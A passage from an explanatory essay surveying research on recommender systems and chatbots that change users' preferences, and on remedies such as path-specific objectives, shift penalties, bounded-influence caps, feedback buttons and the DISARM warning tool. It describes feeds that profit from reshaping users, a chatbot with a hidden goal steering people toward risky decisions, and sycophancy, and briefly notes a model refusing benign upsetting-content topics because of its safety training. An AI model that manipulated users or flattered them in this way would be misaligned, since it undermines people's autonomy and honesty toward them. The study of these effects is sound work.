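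Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed could adapt when a new job changes a user's interests, but gain nothing from changing those interests itself.

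The researchers tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' study. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since winning loyalty through good recommendations seemed legitimate. Interests still drifted, but more slowly, while accuracy barely fell and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The drift continued because readers in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

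The method therefore protects people only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since switching on the algorithmic feed changed users' opinions about current events within seven weeks.

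The second step of the method is also hard to carry out. Nobody can observe how the same person would have developed with different recommendations, and experiments alone aren't enough to work this out when effects build up over several steps. A company would have to rely on a simulation of its users.

### Penalising the change itself

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method forecasts how a recommender will shift users' preferences, and they also use the forecast to train the recommender. It is rewarded for engagement but penalised when users' preferences move away from the baselines for safe change. The penalty grows with the gap between the value of the chosen items under users' new preferences and their value under the baseline preferences.

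In the simulation, the penalty cut the engagement of a recommender trained by reinforcement learning by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. This was slightly below the 5.71 achieved by a recommender that only looked one step ahead. A company might be reluctant to accept this loss, although some of the lost engagement existed only because the system had changed its users.

A simpler penalty on the invented feed shows why its strength matters. Let the score be

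clicks − λ × rise in the probability that she clicks on outrage

Over ten steps, showing outrage items brings 2.9 more clicks than showing calm items and raises that probability by 0.6. The calm policy therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 2.9 / 0.6, or about 4.8.

| Penalty (λ) | Score for always outrage | Score for always calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

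A penalty of 4 doesn't change what the feed shows, because it still scores highest by showing outrage at every step. If the company's model detected only half of the change in her taste, λ would have to be about 9.7 instead of 4.8 to change this.

Suppose instead that the second item is a beginner's guitar lesson. She is lukewarm about the first lesson but loves them after six, with the same probabilities as in the outrage example. Any penalty strong enough to block the outrage would also block the guitar lessons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, because nobody can list every harmless way for a person to change.

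### Whose preferences should count?

A different baseline could allow the guitar lessons, but someone has to choose it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows how hard that choice is, even for a system that knows everything about a person's preferences and how they change. In one example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The table applies five of the paper's eight objectives to her case.

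| What the assistant tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Alice's wishes when she first gave the instruction | It holds her to them even if she has good reasons to change her mind |
| Her wishes at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her wishes at the end | It may talk her into anything that she will later approve of |
| The wishes she would have had without the assistant | It can't help her do better than she would have done alone |
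| Every set of wishes she could come to have | It may have to do nothing |

The third objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people judge an answer after reading it. Sycophancy is one likely result.

Even the first objective can lead a system to change her wishes, although it looks safest because a system that serves only her original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. The paper gives an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, which he will then hate, so the assistant will have changed what he wants by fulfilling his original wish.

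The last objective is the paper's own proposal. The assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as having no assistant, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that it can't improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, because the man he is now and the conspiracy theorist he could become want opposite things.

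The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob to believe. The same numbers can describe influence that looks harmful or beneficial, depending on the story attached to them, as with outrage and guitar lessons in the invented feed. The paper concludes that designers face a trade-off. They can stick to help that nobody could object to, which often means providing none, or they can judge which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without needing a theory of how to do it.

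#### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would allow some influence and cap the amount. Their "bounded influence" rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at step *t*, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

*B* is a total budget and δ is a cap at each step. Suppose that the baseline in the invented feed is to show only calm items, and that δ is 0.25. The feed may then show outrage at most twice. That is too few times to recover the clicks lost by showing it, so the calm policy is best. Unlike a penalty, which a large enough gain in clicks can outweigh, a cap applies however large the gain would be.

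The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly they got there. The formula also compares *expected* preferences, so a system with an equal chance of pushing someone to either political extreme could score zero. Measuring the distance before averaging, as performative power does, would avoid this.

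Someone still has to choose the baseline for comparison. For a teaching program, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, who is supposed to change pupils. They also admit that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without any intervention is a poor test when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. They ran no experiment, and they leave others to settle the budget, the cap and the measure of distance.

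### What users can tell the system

A platform can avoid some of these judgements by asking people what they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated this with tweets, the feed became calmer but more one-sided. Users can instead steer a feed through their behaviour, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how demanding that is.

The model splits the user much as Kleinberg and colleagues' does, but here the deliberate self decides whether to start each item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that once she starts listening, she stays for 10 minutes on average with the singer and 4 with calm music. A platform that maximises minutes will choose calm music only if she starts the singer's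 songs less than 40 per cent of the time when it offers them, since at 40 per cent they also average 4 minutes per offer (0.4 × 10). To get calm music, she therefore has to turn down the singer's songs more than 60 per cent of the time, even though she would have enjoyed them.

That sacrifice is worthwhile only if she gives enough weight to later recommendations. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can get the algorithm to serve their interests, while those who don't end up serving its objective. The critical horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for the user, shortens it considerably. With such a button, the listener can show that she objects without giving up the song.

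#### Do the controls work?

The button helps in this model because the algorithm interprets it correctly, but those on real platforms may not. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Compared with a control group whose clicks sent YouTube no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent. YouTube may have changed its system since, but the European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's "not interested" button describe a similar problem.

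People use controls that are easy to find and work as promised, as the experiment with voluntary time limits showed. But TikTok's own limits may have backfired for some users, so we know little about what a feature labelled "user control" does until someone has measured its effect.

Some users try to change what algorithms recommend to other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content for this purpose. It also describes a simulated campaign, based on data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved, with little loss of overall accuracy. Few real campaigns could recruit so many people, and bots could use the same method to promote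 worse content.

#### Feeds that take instructions

Language models can also let a user control a recommender by editing a written profile of herself in plain language, for example by adding that she doesn't want films in which a dog dies. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested whether recommenders follow such edits. They took the viewing histories of real film-watchers, had software edit the profiles and re-ranked 100 films for each person. Each edit concerned a film genre or one of 75 kinds of upsetting content, and half of the 100 films had that feature.

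The measure is the chance that a random film with the feature ranks above a random film without it. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| How the recommender ranks films | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| Software compares the profile's text with film descriptions | +6.4 | +4.7 |

Three of the four changes were in the right direction, but they were small. The second method moved unwanted films up the list, probably because a profile that mentions dying dogs resembles the description of a film about a dying dog, even if the profile says the viewer does not want such films. A viewer who used this control to avoid distressing scenes could see more of them.

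Other failures occurred because the recommenders saw only a title and a short description, which may not reveal what happens to the dog. The language model also misread or rejected some of the upsetting topics, probably because of its safety training, and the researchers left those topics out. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so current models may well do better. Real viewers would also write more varied instructions than the software did.

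### Warnings inside a conversation

In a chat, the obvious remedy is to tell people what the chatbot is up to. "Sponsored" labels did little for the e-book shoppers, but a more detailed warning did much better in an experiment by *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In it, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them had a tool called DISARM, which worked in three stages:

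- After the third reply, a notice said that the chatbot could be manipulative.
- A tag under each suspect reply named the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
- Anyone who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase, an explanation of how the tactic might affect them and the hidden goal it might serve.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the tool, and 3.3 points with it. The tool may have succeeded where labels failed because it pointed to particular words and gave people a reason to be suspicious of them, whereas shoppers are used to seeing "Sponsored" next to good products.

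In the experiment, the tool had an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. A company whose chatbot manipulates people is unlikely to publish the plan, so a real tool would have to recognise tactics from the text. The researchers tried this but gave up. Agreement between two human judges was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with the judges was at most 0.11.

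The experiment also did not include an honest chatbot. The warnings rightly made people trust the dishonest one less, but nobody knows how much good advice they would have rejected if the tool had raised false alarms. Awareness did not always lead to resistance. People with the tool showed no resistance in 40.5 per cent of their messages, and their intention to follow the advice fell less than their trust in the chatbot's motives. The researchers worry that such a tool could reassure people enough to keep them talking to a chatbot they ought to leave.

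#### Keeping advice apart from sales

A company could instead remove the conflict of interest. One model would answer the question without knowing who the sponsors are, and separate software would put advertisements beside the answer. Newspapers have long tried to separate their reporters from their advertising departments in the same way.

The e-book experiment included a condition close to this separation. When sponsors got only the first places in the chat and the books kept their original descriptions, far fewer readers chose a sponsored book than when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. The main drawback is therefore that sponsors would pay less. Separation also leaves other sources of bias in place, such as a model's tendency to favour its own developer's products or to agree with the user.

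#### Boosting

A warning tool helps only while it is running. *Boosting* instead improves people's own ability to make decisions, so that they can cope in settings that nobody has made safe for them. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted it with nudging in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). Unlike a nudge, which can work on someone who never notices it, a boost requires the person to learn something and then choose to use it.

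Short training can help people resist unwanted steering. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to reason about conditional probabilities in less than two hours, largely by having them turn percentages into counts of people. A patient with that habit who heard "90 per cent survive" would also think of the ten in every hundred who don't, so the wording would influence them much less. In a trial in the Dominican Republic, teaching small-business owners simple rules of thumb improved their bookkeeping more than a standard accounting course did.

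Chatbot users might benefit from a habit of asking the same question from the other side. The man who walked out of the family dinner could describe the evening as his brother would and see whether the chatbot now agrees with the brother. This takes a minute and exposes a chatbot that sides with whoever is typing. However, these training studies did not involve chatbots, so their results may not carry over. Boosting also requires the most effort from people when they are least able to make it, such as during a crisis at two in the morning. A company could also use boosting as an excuse to leave a harmful design alone.

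### The objection that every remedy steers too

All these remedies change what people do. Turning autoplay off by default leads some viewers to go to bed earlier, a shift penalty keeps users near a baseline that somebody chose, and DISARM moved people away from a chatbot's advice. A critic might say that if steering is unavoidable, regulators and designers are only replacing the company's preferences with their own.

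The first half of the objection is correct, and Kanwal and Tran accept it. They regard influence on preferences as natural and want to govern it, not abolish it. But the second half doesn't follow. A path-specific objective removes the system's gain from changing a user without specifying what she should want instead. A screen-time limit that she sets herself carries out her own decision, and she can cancel it. By contrast, a secret penalty with "no change" as its baseline favours whatever she liked when she signed up, and she can't find out about it or object.

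The objection is strongest where leaving people alone would also harm them. A feed that preserves the tastes of someone with a gambling addiction is hardly neutral, and a system that helps him stop has to treat some of his wishes as better than others. He can partly settle which wishes should count by asking for help in advance, as Alice did with her diet, but the assistant must still decide what to do if he later withdraws that request.
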